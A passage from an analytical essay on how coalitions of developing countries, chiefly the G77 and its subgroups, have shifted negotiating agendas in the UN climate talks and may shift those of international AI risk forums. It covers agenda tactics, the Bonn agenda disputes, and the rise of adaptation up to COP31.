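# How Coalitions of Developing Countries Reshape the Agendas of International AI Risk Forums

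## Developing-country blocs, AI forums and the meaning of an agenda shift

Developing countries often negotiate at the United Nations in coalitions, and those coalitions have changed what some negotiations are about. The best-known case is climate change. Early talks under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) dealt mainly with cutting emissions. Over the next three decades, the largest coalition, the Group of 77, and smaller allied groups pushed the talks to give more attention to protection against a changing climate, money to pay for that protection, and harm that had not been prevented.

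The focus of AI diplomacy has shifted much faster than that of the climate talks, which offer the longest record of a comparable change. The first international AI summit, in 2023, was about the dangers of the most advanced systems. By 2026 the summits focused on access to AI, its adoption and economic development. It is less clear whether developing countries caused this shift, and whether work on the original dangers will continue.

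### The Group of 77 and the smaller blocs

A bloc is a group of states that agrees on common positions and negotiates through shared spokespeople. The largest at the UN is the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven developing countries founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. It kept its name as others joined and now has 134 members, more than two thirds of the states in the UN.

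The G77's purpose has always been economic. According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, it coordinates its members in the General Assembly on economic, financial and budget questions, while the Non-Aligned Movement handles disarmament and international security. AI raises both kinds of questions, but those that reach the G77 will tend to be framed as questions about development.

The chair of the Group of 77 rotates each year between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and Uruguay holds it in New York for 2026. Drawing on more than 14 years as a negotiator for Botswana, Lesolle (2009) explains in *The Group of 77 and China's participation in climate change negotiations* that the chair speaks for all members only where they have already agreed, and that each country or subgroup can take its own position on any other point.

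The Group of 77 usually speaks as "the G77 and China", but sources disagree on whether China is a member. The group's history page counts China among its members, while *China, always a member of the Global South* (2023), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described China as working with the group "though not a member". *The Group of 77 in the international climate negotiations* (Kasa, Gullberg and Heggelund, 2007) called China an "associate" member with an influential role. The distinction makes little practical difference in the climate talks, but it may matter more in AI, where China is also one of the leading developers.

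The G77's cohesion is a little surprising, since its members include both Singapore and Somalia. The usual explanation is a shared concern with poverty. Kasa and colleagues added that many members are politically weak states that look to the UN to protect their sovereignty and support their development. On many subjects, though, members are usually divided. "Developing countries are rarely unified," Jennifer Allan of the International Institute for Sustainable Development told VOA.

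Much of the disagreement is between smaller blocs. The UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* describes 16 official negotiating groups in the climate talks, and many developing countries belong to several. The counts below come from the UNFCCC's *List of Negotiating Groups*, except for the number of least developed countries. That figure is 43 (WTO, 2026), because Laos left the category on 24 November 2026.

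| Bloc | Members | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 | 134 | Developing countries at every level of income |
| African Group | 54 | The states of Africa |
| Least developed countries (LDCs) | 43 | Countries that meet UN tests of low income and weak development |
| Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) | 39 | Small islands and low-lying coastal states |
| Like-Minded Developing Countries | 25 | A self-selected group that includes China, India, Saudi Arabia and Iran |

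AOSIS and the Like-Minded group are furthest apart. Small island states founded AOSIS in 1990, and they lobby for the strongest measures against climate change because rising seas threaten their territory. Carbon Brief's *The UNFCCC negotiating alliances* noted that this has often allied them informally with the European Union. The Like-Minded group, which includes major oil producers, has instead defended a strict division between the duties of developed and developing countries. It has no chair, so each spokesperson takes one issue, and the UNFCCC (2026) lists a Chinese official among them.

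A UN classification determines membership of the LDC group, so a country that develops far enough eventually leaves. The African Group dates from the first climate conference in 1995. According to Lesolle, it was the only regional group within the G77 that negotiated actively as a bloc.

Because the blocs overlap, one government can be on several sides of an argument. Sudan belongs to the G77, the African Group, the Arab States, the LDCs, the Like-Minded group and a coalition of rainforest nations. Niue, Palau and Tuvalu belong to AOSIS but not to the G77, the largest bloc.

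BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, though it has since admitted other members, and its leaders hold their own summits. It is not one of the 16 groups in the climate talks, and Russia is not in the G77. The other four countries in its name coordinate on climate as BASIC.

### The climate talks and their vocabulary

The UNFCCC is the treaty under which almost every government has agreed to act against dangerous climate change. It entered into force in 1994 and has 198 parties, which meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. It led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The parties take nearly all their decisions by consensus. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traced this practice to a dispute before the first COP. The draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last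 resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters objected because they hoped to keep the power to block a strong agreement. Donor countries wanted consensus on money, where developing countries could outvote them. The parties have never resolved the dispute, so consensus applies by default.

In practice, consensus means that no party states an objection when the president of the conference proposes a text for adoption. The president partly decides how many objections are enough to block a decision. Six countries prevented the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, but a year later in Cancún the president overruled Bolivia, the only country to object.

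Countries blocked the main political statement at the most recent conference, COP31 in Antalya. On 22 November 2026 its president, Murat Kurum, told delegates, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text" (Xinhua, *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries had rejected a draft without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance.

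In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU. Their account, which relies on unnamed sources, also describes splits within two blocs. Some members of AOSIS and the LDCs sided with the EU on fossil fuels, while others from both groups joined the Like-Minded, Arab and African groups against it.

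Four terms recur in these negotiations:

- **Mitigation** means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Closing a coal plant is mitigation.
- **Adaptation** means adjusting to the effects of climate change, for instance with a sea wall or drought-resistant crops.
- **Loss and damage** is the harm that mitigation and adaptation have not prevented, such as farmland that the sea has covered for good.
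- **Climate finance** is money provided or mobilised for climate action, above all from developed to developing countries. "Mobilised" money includes private investment that public funds help to attract.

Much of the politics follows from a difference in who benefits. Mitigation helps every country, wherever emissions are cut, while an adaptation measure such as a sea wall helps the people behind it.

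### Frontier AI and the two kinds of AI forum

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI when the first summit met in 2023 but no longer is. Frontier risk is the danger of severe, large-scale harm from such systems, through misuse or loss of human control. One example is a model that helps someone with no laboratory training produce a dangerous virus. Loan-scoring software that discriminates against poor applicants may do harm, but it is not a frontier risk.

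Governments discuss these matters in two kinds of forum. The first is the AI summit series, where the host government sends the invitations and picks the theme. The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next in Seoul in May 2024, followed by France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

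Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) assessed this arrangement before the Paris meeting in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They argued that a single host can reach decisive results but may favour its own national interests, while an open process includes more views but can lose focus. They proposed a core group for work on the most advanced systems and a broader track for everyone else. The 16 suggested core members included China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are all on the UNFCCC's list of the G77 and China, but no country from Africa or Latin America. The criteria, which included national AI capability and concentration of expert talent, made that outcome likely.

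The second kind of forum is the UN process, which any member state may join. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first session, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

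The G77 is an established bloc at the UN, with a membership, a chair and a habit of issuing joint statements. AI summit hosts instead invite governments one by one, so a developing country that wants to change a summit's theme may do better to host it than to organise a coalition within it.

### What an agenda consists of

Here, a forum's agenda means the topics to which it gives formal items, agreed text, negotiating time, money and institutions. The ordinary meaning, a list of topics, is not enough to judge whether a forum's priorities have changed, because a topic can stay on the list for decades while nobody works on it.

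*Items* are the subjects that delegates have formally agreed to take up, and they are hard to remove. Under the climate talks' draft rules, an unfinished item returns automatically at the next session unless the conference decides otherwise. Adoption of those rules has itself been an agenda item since 1995, and Depledge described the yearly consultations on it as almost perfunctory.

*Text* is the wording that governments accept, and small changes to it can matter a lot. At the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, governments changed the "phaseout" of coal to a "phase down" at the last minute, after objections mainly from China, India and South Africa.

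*Time* is the scarcest of the five during a conference. In 2013 a dispute over a new agenda item that Russia wanted took up an entire session of one of the climate convention's working bodies.

*Money* covers both promises and payments. At COP31 governments left undecided a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, as Carbon Brief reported.

*Institutions* are the funds, panels, secretariats and work programmes that continue after a meeting ends. The climate talks, for example, have an Adaptation Fund. The early AI summits led to an international scientific report on AI safety and encouraged governments to set up national AI safety institutes.

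The five are not equally strong evidence of a new agenda. A change in budgets or staff is stronger evidence than a change only in the text of a declaration, because a government can easily concede a paragraph, whereas somebody has to pay into a fund every year.

### Four things that can happen to the original concern

Suppose a town has a fire-safety committee that meets one evening a month, buys smoke alarms and employs an inspector. Tenants from a run-down estate join it, and they want the town to repair their homes. Their complaint is fair, and it overlaps with the committee's work because old wiring starts fires.

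**Addition** means that new subjects join an agenda while the original agenda keeps its text, money and institutions. For example, a fire safety committee that takes on repairs sets aside a second evening and finds a separate budget for them. Alarms are still installed and the inspector still makes the rounds. Fire safety now takes up a smaller share of the committee's total time, which is hard to avoid when a subject is added, but it still gets all the hours it needs.

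**Absorption** occurs when the forum keeps the original concern only by redefining it as part of the new subject. The committee renames itself the Decent Homes Committee, and fire becomes one more reason to replace bad wiring. Members still bring up fire at every meeting, but nobody inspects the fuel depot on the edge of town because it isn't a housing problem.

**Sidelining** means the original concern loses text, time, money or institutions in the forum. Suppose a committee keeps fire safety as the last item on its agenda, but most meetings end before anyone gets to it. When the fire inspector retires, the committee spends the salary on roofs instead of hiring a replacement.

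**Forum shift** is the outcome in which those who care about a concern take it to another forum. For example, shopkeepers worried about a fire at the nearby depot might stop coming to the general meeting and meet the fire chief on Thursdays instead. They may get more done because the group is smaller and shares the same worry, but the tenants, whose homes could also burn, have no seat at the Thursday meeting.

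Absorption is the easiest of the four outcomes to miss. The word "fire" would come up in the minutes as often as before, so a reader would have to check which fires the committee was still trying to prevent. One outcome can also follow another, as when the shopkeepers leave because the committee no longer gets to their agenda item.

The same agenda shift can have different causes, and the committee's minutes could look much the same in each case. The tenants might have forced the change by refusing to approve the alarm budget until repairs were on the list. Or the mayor, who chairs the committee and chooses its members, might have invited the tenants in order to be seen mending houses before an election.

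## How a bloc of weaker states changes what is negotiated

Weaker states can rarely pay or force stronger ones to take up a new subject. They rely mostly on the rules of the meeting and on the stronger states' wish to reach an agreement. Each of their tactics works only under particular conditions, and some are better at stopping a negotiation than at adding subjects to it.

### Refusing consensus and delaying the agenda

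Refusing consensus works only if the forum decides by consensus and there are enough objectors that the chair will not overrule them. The objectors must also be able to do without a decision more easily than the other side can. One example is the dispute over the Mitigation Work Programme, a series of dialogues on how to cut emissions faster. Parties had agreed to run it until November 2026 and then decide whether to continue. Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of the 2026 June Climate Meetings*, reported that the least developed countries wanted to make it permanent, while India, Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates opposed any extension. The opponents only had to withhold agreement. According to Chatterjee and Kung, parties still had no consensus at COP31 that November, so the item passed automatically to the next session.

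Strong states can refuse too, as the EU did over the Antalya pact. A refusal by itself preserves the status quo, so a bloc that wants something new, such as money, has to attach a demand to its refusal.

A bloc can also refuse earlier, when the parties adopt the agenda. Under the draft rules in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), the secretariat prepares a provisional agenda with the president's agreement, including items that parties have proposed in time. Later proposals go into a supplementary version. When the session opens, the parties adopt the agenda and may add, delete, defer or amend items. They need consensus for this as well, so a single country can propose a subject or try to keep one off the agenda.

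Some proposals do reach the agenda. In *What's on the agenda?* (2024), Allan and Bhandary compiled 218 agendas of the climate talks from 1995 to 2019. They noted that parties accepted an item on deforestation from Costa Rica and Papua New Guinea in 2005 but not India's 2011 request for one on intellectual property. In the World Economic Forum's *What gets prioritized and ignored at UN climate negotiations?* (2022), the same researchers described a place on the agenda as "procedural armour" because it lets negotiations on the topic proceed. Even so, the UNFCCC's *Agenda as adopted* (2026) for COP31 listed three items as "held in abeyance", meaning that parties keep them on the agenda but agree not to discuss them.

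A bloc gains leverage by delaying the agenda if the other parties are in a hurry and cannot start work without one. If the chairs let work start on a provisional agenda, the bloc loses most of that leverage until the end of the session, when negotiators need formal conclusions to take home.

### Drafts, numbers and chairs

Negotiators spend much of their time amending existing drafts, so a bloc can gain by writing the first one. At the first COP in 1995, the small island states proposed that developed countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions by at least 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. Kasa and colleagues recounted that most of the G77 supported cuts by developed countries, but oil exporters held up decisions until a "green" group within the G77 bypassed them.

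A bloc that wants to table a common draft has to settle its differences before the session and have people who can write the text. Lesolle noted that the G77 often lacked the money to meet between sessions and develop specific positions. The group partly addresses this by appointing coordinators for particular subjects. Bueno Rubial and Siegele (2020) interviewed several of its lead coordinators on adaptation for *Coordination of the G77 and China on Adaptation* and judged the role particularly important in defending the subject.

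Parties fight hard over even an informal text if it might become the starting point for the next session. In June 2026 the Like-Minded, Arab and African groups insisted that a note on the Mitigation Work Programme contain only headings. The EU, AOSIS and others wanted it to record the views countries had expressed. The session ended without agreement on any document.

Large numbers help a coalition most where states vote. A united G77 could win a vote in the General Assembly. In the climate talks, donors resisted deciding money by a two-thirds vote. If every state took part, a two-thirds majority would be 132 votes, and the G77 has 134 members.

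When a forum decides by consensus, a bloc's size helps it less directly than in a vote. A meeting's president who can overrule one country's objection would find it much harder to overrule a hundred countries. This works only if the members stay together, and even a large majority cannot make a donor pay.

A state that chairs a meeting can influence its timetable and texts. Under the draft rules, the COP president has "complete control of the proceedings" but remains under the authority of the parties and may not also act as a national delegate. The presidency normally rotates among the UN's five regional groups, so developing countries hold it regularly.

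A president can sometimes bring in a subject that has no agenda item, provided no party objects strongly enough to block it. Chile did this as president of the 2019 COP, whose main decision refers to the ocean. When parties in Belém could not agree in 2025 on plans for moving away from fossil fuels, Brazil's presidency announced that it would develop "roadmaps" itself. This kept the subject under discussion, but without the parties' joint agreement. The host of an AI summit starts with more freedom to choose the subjects.

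### Fairness and linkage

Appeals to fairness in the climate talks start from a phrase in the 1992 convention, "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all countries share the duty to act, but not equally. Developing countries argue that the industrialised countries caused most of the problem, so they should cut emissions first and help pay for the rest. Kasa and colleagues observed that industrialised countries tend to stress the word "common" and developing countries the word "differentiated". The Kyoto Protocol partly followed the developing countries' reading, since it required only industrialised countries to cut emissions in its first period.

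An appeal to fairness is much stronger when the other side has already accepted the principle or made a promise that anyone can check. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, but they missed the deadline. Speakers for developing countries could then cite a specific failure as well as a general injustice. A fairness argument can also serve a state whose main interest is something else, such as an oil exporter that would rather discuss what other countries owe than its own oil production.

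The last tactic, issue linkage, makes agreement on one subject depend on agreement on another. It requires each side to want something the other can withhold, and to trust the other to deliver. Linkage succeeded at the COP27 climate summit in 2022. The package that created a fund for loss and damage also included work programmes on mitigation and on a global adaptation goal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 June 2023* (2023). Seven months later, an attempt to link mitigation and finance ended with neither on the agenda.

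### The Bonn agenda dispute of June 2023

Each June, two permanent bodies of the climate convention meet in Bonn to prepare decisions for the next COP. In March 2023 the EU and the Environmental Integrity Group, which includes Switzerland, South Korea and Mexico, asked them to put the new Mitigation Work Programme on their agendas.

The session opened on Monday 5 June without an agreed agenda. The chairs delayed the opening meeting until the afternoon and then started work on provisional agendas. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2023) reported that the early consultations also covered a proposal by the G77 and China on national adaptation plans.

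On 7 June, Bolivia, on behalf of the Like-Minded group, proposed another item on "urgently scaling up financial support from developed country Parties". Some delegates called it a "counter item". The group said it could not accept the mitigation item without the finance item.

The parties argued in public on 12 June. The Arab Group backed Bolivia. The EU, the United States, the UK, Canada, Norway and Switzerland replied that the mitigation programme already allowed discussion of finance, and the EU complained that the proposal had come after work had begun. The Like-Minded group answered that the mitigation item had also been added late and had no mandate for that session, and that finance needed negotiations, but the existing talks were only dialogues.

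Developing countries were on both sides of the dispute. AOSIS called the mitigation programme a priority, and a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries also supported it. Venezuela, speaking for a left-wing Latin American alliance, offered to adopt the agenda without the mitigation item, but the EU, the Environmental Integrity Group and the Latin American and Caribbean group refused.

The two bodies adopted their agendas on the evening of Wednesday 14 June, a day before closing, with neither item on them. Negotiators had meanwhile held four days of consultations on mitigation. The chairs promised to record these in an informal note under their own authority, so the discussions had no formal outcome. In UN Climate Change's *Bonn Climate Conference Closes With Progress on Key Issues* (2023), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, spoke of "having taken nearly two weeks to agree an agenda",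 though nine days had passed.

The Like-Minded group had blocked the item it opposed but failed to get the one it proposed. How much of a defeat this was depends on what its members wanted. Tom Evans of the think tank E3G told Carbon Brief that countries such as Saudi Arabia could use the finance obligations of developed countries "as a shield" against talk of ending fossil-fuel investment. Bolivia's complaint about broken promises was still fair, and the same group could have had both motives.

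The agenda dispute also hurt developing countries. Negotiators made little progress in Bonn on the global goal for adaptation, and some delegates said that it had become a "hostage" of the dispute. The delay did not keep mitigation out of that year's main decision, adopted in Dubai in December, which called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

Two years later the Like-Minded group tried again, this time submitting its proposals before the session. It wanted one agenda item on developed countries' duty to provide climate finance and another on trade measures that restrict developing countries' exports. The session opened on 16 June 2025, and parties adopted the agendas at around 6 pm the next day, according to Down To Earth's *Bonn Climate Conference 2025* (2025). Stiell said parties spent 30 hours negotiating them.

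Again neither item went onto the agendas, but this time the group got more in return. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–26 June 2025* (2025), the chairs agreed to hold substantive consultations on finance and report back in November, when parties could consider a separate item. Trade would be discussed under existing items, and a footnote would note this.

These subjects did reach the negotiations at Belém that November. Consultations there covered finance duties and trade measures together with the gap in countries' emission pledges, and led to the conference's main decision. Bansard and colleagues noted that parties adopted the Bonn agendas quickly in June 2026. Proposals for separate items on trade and on tripling adaptation finance failed at COP31, but trade by then had its own series of dialogues, as Carbon Brief reported.

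A bloc that delays an agenda seems to win consultations and footnotes more easily than formal agenda items. These smaller gains can still matter if they bring the subject into later negotiations.

### A numerical example of linkage

Suppose a frontier state, one that builds the most advanced AI, wants a safety accord, and a developing state wants an access package of computing power and training. The accord would benefit the developing state somewhat but cost it more, perhaps because it would have to enforce controls it can barely afford. The frontier state would have to pay for the access package. The numbers are invented, and each side gets 0 if they reach no agreement.

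| Agreement | Frontier state | Developing state |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety accord alone | +6 | −2 |
| Access package alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

If each agreement needs both states' consent, neither can pass alone, because the developing state would reject the accord and the frontier state would reject the package. Together, the two agreements leave both states better off by 3, so linking them makes agreement possible.

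This assumes that both sides keep their word. Suppose instead that the accord takes effect at once, but the frontier state delivers the package only with probability *p*. The developing state's expected gain is then 5*p* − 2, so it should accept only if *p* is at least 0.4. At *p* = 0.3, its expected gain is −0.5, and it does better to refuse.

The frontier state, by contrast, gains more if it promises the package and then doesn't deliver it, as long as the developing state still expects enough to sign. If the frontier state pays only when it delivers, its expected gain is 6 − 3*p*, which is 3 when delivery is certain and 4.8 when *p* is 0.4. A missed promise makes later bargains harder because it gives the other side a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. This may be part of why the $100 billion came up so often in Bonn, even in arguments about mitigation.

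Now suppose the frontier state can obtain the whole accord without the developing state's consent. It gains 6 by acting alone and 3 by agreeing to the package, so it acts alone. The developing state may still lose 2, and it has no leverage because its consent is no longer required. This is true even though it needs access as much as before and its case is just as fair.

In an intermediate case, the accord would be worth 2 to the frontier state without the developing state, so the linked deal at 3 is still better. With these numbers, and if delivery is certain, the frontier state will agree to the package only if the developing state's participation adds at least 3 to the accord's value. In the climate talks, the consensus rule gives even a small island state some power over the text, but it has almost no emissions cuts to withhold. China and India have both kinds of leverage. For AI, developing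 states' leverage depends largely on how well a safety agreement would work if only the few states that build frontier systems joined.

### What holds the G77 together, and what unity costs

A common position has to be acceptable to every member, so it is often vague on the points where members differ most. In the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the closing statements at Bonn in 2023, Cuba spoke for the G77 and China about research and a fair transition for workers, but did not mention the mitigation item, on which AOSIS and the Like-Minded group had disagreed for days. The smaller blocs addressed that item in their own statements.

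Agreement also takes time. Lesolle wrote that members often spent longer seeking harmony than discussing their priorities and strategy. He described distrust when the larger developing countries tried to take charge. In his account, a few large emitters dominated the group's negotiating for many years, and adaptation, which mattered most to the poorer majority, became a priority only later. The large emitters were also better placed to earn money from a scheme that paid for emission cuts in developing countries.

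The sharpest split in the G77 is between oil exporters and the countries most exposed to climate change. Kasa and colleagues used members' incomes and emissions per head, along with earlier studies of the negotiations, to divide the group into emerging powers, oil exporters, and poor or vulnerable states. Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) held the G77 chair for five of the seven years from 1998 to 2004. They also had enough staff to dominate group meetings and help poorer members' small delegations, which made the whole group more capable but gave the exporters more say in it.

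OPEC members used this position to seek compensation for lost oil revenue, and Kasa and colleagues reported that one such demand delayed a fund meant mainly for adaptation. Their evidence on OPEC's methods comes largely from a 2004 report by Dessai for WWF, an environmental group with a stake in the argument, though it is easy to check who held the chair. Kasa and colleagues expected the emerging powers to stay in the G77, where they could avoid new commitments, while making separate energy deals with rich countries, as China and India were already doing.

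That analysis explains unity mainly by what members gain from it, while other scholars put more weight on identity. *The G-77, BASIC, and global climate governance* cites Najam (2005) on developing countries' changing role in environmental governance and Williams (2005) on their coalition. Both attributed collective action less to objective circumstances than to members' willingness to adopt a shared identity. Williams also called the construction of a North–South divide "an integral part of the bargaining process". On this view, a member might stand by the group even where its own interests differ, because being part of "the South" is useful in a negotiation.

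Vihma, Mulugetta and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen (2011), in *Negotiating solidarity?*, found some truth in both explanations. They examined climate debates from 2007 to 2010 in the UN Security Council, the General Assembly, the Commission on Sustainable Development and the climate convention. They found that conflicts of interest within the G77 were growing and its common identity was eroding very slowly, while its subgroups were becoming more united. They thought a formal break-up highly unlikely but left open how well the G77 would work as a bloc. This fits the events in Bonn well, where the G77 survived the dispute but its subgroups did most of the bargaining.

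The G77 has a reputation for opaque decision-making, according to Novoselova and Baumann (2026), who interviewed G77 and Western representatives for a study in the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*. A united front may therefore reflect real agreement, or only the reluctance of smaller members to object.

Rich countries can also use the divisions among developing countries. Lesolle recalled that at talks in Bangkok in October 2009, some rich countries proposed focusing on the countries least able to cope with climate change. The poorest members of the bloc had reason to welcome the idea, but it would have excluded the richer members. Saudi Arabia, China, India and Brazil were among those that opposed any such division, arguing that climate change harms all developing countries.

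## How adaptation became a main subject of the climate talks

The 1992 climate convention already mentioned adaptation, but developing countries also wanted plans, institutions, negotiating time and money for it. Over the next 34 years they got most of these, usually later than they had hoped, though funding commitments remained vague.

### From the 1992 convention to Cancún

In Article 4.4 of the convention, developed countries agreed to help particularly vulnerable developing countries in "meeting costs of adaptation". The article sets no amount or deadline. In *History and Politics of Climate Change Adaptation at the UNFCCC*, Singh and Bose (2018) regard this commitment as a legal obligation and blame slow progress since then mainly on developed countries' unwillingness to pay. They wrote for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, while working for the charity ActionAid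 and the Third World Network. Their account of motives is therefore partisan, but the decisions they list are on the public record.

At the first COP in 1995, parties divided adaptation into three stages: studying the impacts, preparing for them and carrying out projects. They spent the next few years on the Kyoto Protocol, which was about mitigation. Singh and Bose add that developed countries found adaptation awkward to discuss because it seemed to mean accepting responsibility for climate change.

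Parties created the first institutions for adaptation at COP7 in Marrakesh in 2001. They agreed on a work programme under which each of the least developed countries (LDCs) would list its most urgent adaptation needs. They created a fund to pay for the lists and the projects on them, and a group of experts to help. They also set up a Special Climate Change Fund and, under the Kyoto Protocol, an Adaptation Fund for projects in developing countries. Singh and Bose describe what parties adopted at Marrakesh but not which bloc proposed each part, although the LDCs clearly had the most to gain.

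The Nairobi Work Programme was a smaller step. Parties created it in 2005 and gave it its present name a year later, at the Nairobi COP. It is meant to help developing countries understand and measure their vulnerability, and it has become a hub for knowledge about adaptation, but it does not pay for projects such as sea walls. According to Singh and Bose, negotiators in these years nearly always discussed adaptation as part of another topic, such as technology transfer or sharing lessons learned.

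By COP13 in Bali in 2007, the demand was to treat adaptation as a subject in its own right. The Bali Action Plan made it a separate "pillar" of the talks on a new agreement, which gave it its own negotiating time. The new status did not always make much difference. Juan Hoffmaister of Bolivia, who coordinated the G77's work on adaptation in 2015, recalled that a session at the 2009 Copenhagen conference closed without the adaptation group in the room.

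In 2010 parties agreed on the Cancún Adaptation Framework, which gave adaptation the same priority as mitigation, as developing countries had been asking. The framework committed all countries to plan for adaptation and assess their vulnerability, according to their responsibilities and means. Parties also created an Adaptation Committee and decided that much of the new multilateral money for adaptation should go through a new Green Climate Fund. The LDCs could now prepare long-term national adaptation plans as well as lists of urgent needs, and a year later parties invited other developing countries to do the same.

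### What developing countries asked for in Paris

Before the 2015 Paris conference, governments had to decide what their "nationally determined contributions", the climate plans at the centre of the new agreement, would contain. An earlier framework had given adaptation the same priority as mitigation, but developed countries wanted the plans to cover only mitigation. The Like-Minded Developing Countries wanted them to cover adaptation and finance too. Singh and Bose call this one of the biggest political fights before the conference.

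Hoffmaister set out the G77's aims at a side event on 30 November. He called adaptation the "forgotten child" of the convention, according to Ajit's report *Developing country negotiators set out their views on Paris agreement*, and said that people had often taken any talk of it to mean "no mitigation". He wanted the treaty to build on the Cancún framework and to secure the institutions that already existed. He complained that the expert group from Marrakesh still had to justify its existence every three years. He also thought it unacceptable to leave adaptation as only a matter of cooperation between countries.

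Three days later he accused developed countries of negotiating in bad faith. "Every paragraph of our proposals was rejected," he told a meeting of all parties, and old wording from June had reappeared in some places. Chee and Raman described two kinds of refusal in *G77 frustrated at refusal of developed countries to negotiate key issues*. One was to put words in square brackets, which mark language that parties have not agreed. Several unnamed sources told them that the United States and Australia had bracketed the word "support" in the draft article on adaptation. The other was to insert a "no text" option, meaning that the treaty would contain nothing on the point. A developed country did this to the section on adaptation finance, and the G77 heard that parties would deal with the issue elsewhere.

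The EU replied that it had offered many compromises and that developing countries had their own "no text" options on issues important to the EU. Chee and Raman answered that those options had been there from the beginning, while developed countries were adding theirs late. Like Ajit, they wrote for the Third World Network, so these accounts give little space to the developed countries' side.

Parties adopted the agreement on 12 December, nine days after Hoffmaister's complaint. By then, several of the refusals had softened.

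| What developing countries sought | What the Paris Agreement contains |
|---|---|
| National contributions that cover more than mitigation | Article 3 covers adaptation, finance, technology and capacity building as well |
| A long-term goal for adaptation, linked to the temperature goal | Article 7 has such a goal, without numbers |
| Recognition of the adaptation they carry out themselves | Article 7 commits parties to recognise it |
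| An assessment of whether the support they receive is adequate | Parties review adaptation and support in a "global stocktake" every five years |
| Concrete steps towards an even split of finance between mitigation and adaptation | Under Article 9, finance "should aim to achieve a balance" |

Even the bracketed word survived, since Article 7 promises developing countries "continuous and enhanced international support". But the article doesn't set an amount for any particular donor. Developed countries conceded most on principles and procedures, and least on wording that could have required them to pay.

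The argument about contributions continued after Paris, when parties negotiated the detailed guidance for them. Developed countries again wanted to discuss only mitigation, according to Singh and Bose, and the Like-Minded group kept citing Article 3.

### Measuring the global goal

The adaptation goal in Article 7 of the Paris Agreement came from a proposal by the African Group. It commits parties to "enhancing adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability to climate change". Parties can measure mitigation in tonnes of emissions and degrees of warming, but adaptation has no common unit, so nobody could tell from the wording of the goal whether the world was meeting it.

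In Dubai in 2023, parties adopted a framework with 11 targets for the global goal on adaptation. Seven cover subjects such as water, food and health, and the other four cover the stages of adaptation, from assessing risks to monitoring results. None sets an amount of finance, although the G77 has long argued that countries cannot reach the goal without finance, technology and capacity building.

At Belém in 2025, parties agreed on 59 indicators for measuring progress towards the targets, giving governments their first shared list to report against. Each country can choose whether to test the indicators and use them in its reports. Parties will review both the indicators and the framework in 2029.

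The Belém talks also produced a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035. The G77 welcomed the call in its closing statement, which appears in EnviroNews Nigeria's *AGESI reacts as G77 and China lament COP30's shortcomings on adaptation fund*, but regretted that parties had reached no decision on the Adaptation Fund. In June of that year, the group had put forward its own draft decision on national adaptation plans, *G77 + China Proposal*. Its preamble still had several competing phrases in brackets for the shortage of adaptation finance, including "gap in" and "need for".

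The goal of tripling adaptation finance means little until parties agree on a baseline. At COP31 in Antalya, the G77 asked for a baseline, a path towards the target and a way of tracking the money. Hong (2026) reported in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re: global goal on adaptation* that the African Group also wanted a technical paper on the options and a workshop in June 2027. Developed countries again proposed "no text" on adaptation finance. According to *Week One Recap*, by the think tank Power Shift Africa, the EU, the UK and Norway wanted to discuss the baseline and delivery only in the separate finance talks. Hoffmaister had heard much the same answer in Paris 11 years earlier.

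COP31 adopted decisions on the global goal on adaptation, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund, even though the Antalya pact failed. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that a technical task force will improve the Belém indicators using the results of countries' voluntary tests. A late draft of the decision, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), called for the task force to finish in November 2027. The Adaptation Fund will move from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, and developing countries will keep a majority on its 17-member board.

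Chatterjee and Kung considered the outcomes weak and blamed resistance from developed countries. The transfer of the fund may still prove useful, since the last round of Kyoto targets ended in 2020 and negotiations now take place under the Paris Agreement. By this point, adaptation had its own agenda items, agreed text, negotiating time and institutions. Developing countries had gained least on funding.

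### How much credit the G77 deserves

Bueno Rubial and Siegele linked adaptation's rise to a struggle for parity that developing countries fought first alone and later in groups. In *Adaptation in the UNFCCC: how the G77 & China shaped the agenda*, Ruiz-Campillo and Bueno Rubial (2025) tried to identify how the G77 brought about that rise. They studied negotiating texts, official statements and key agreements from 1997 to 2023, and divided those years into three periods by how prominent adaptation was within the group.

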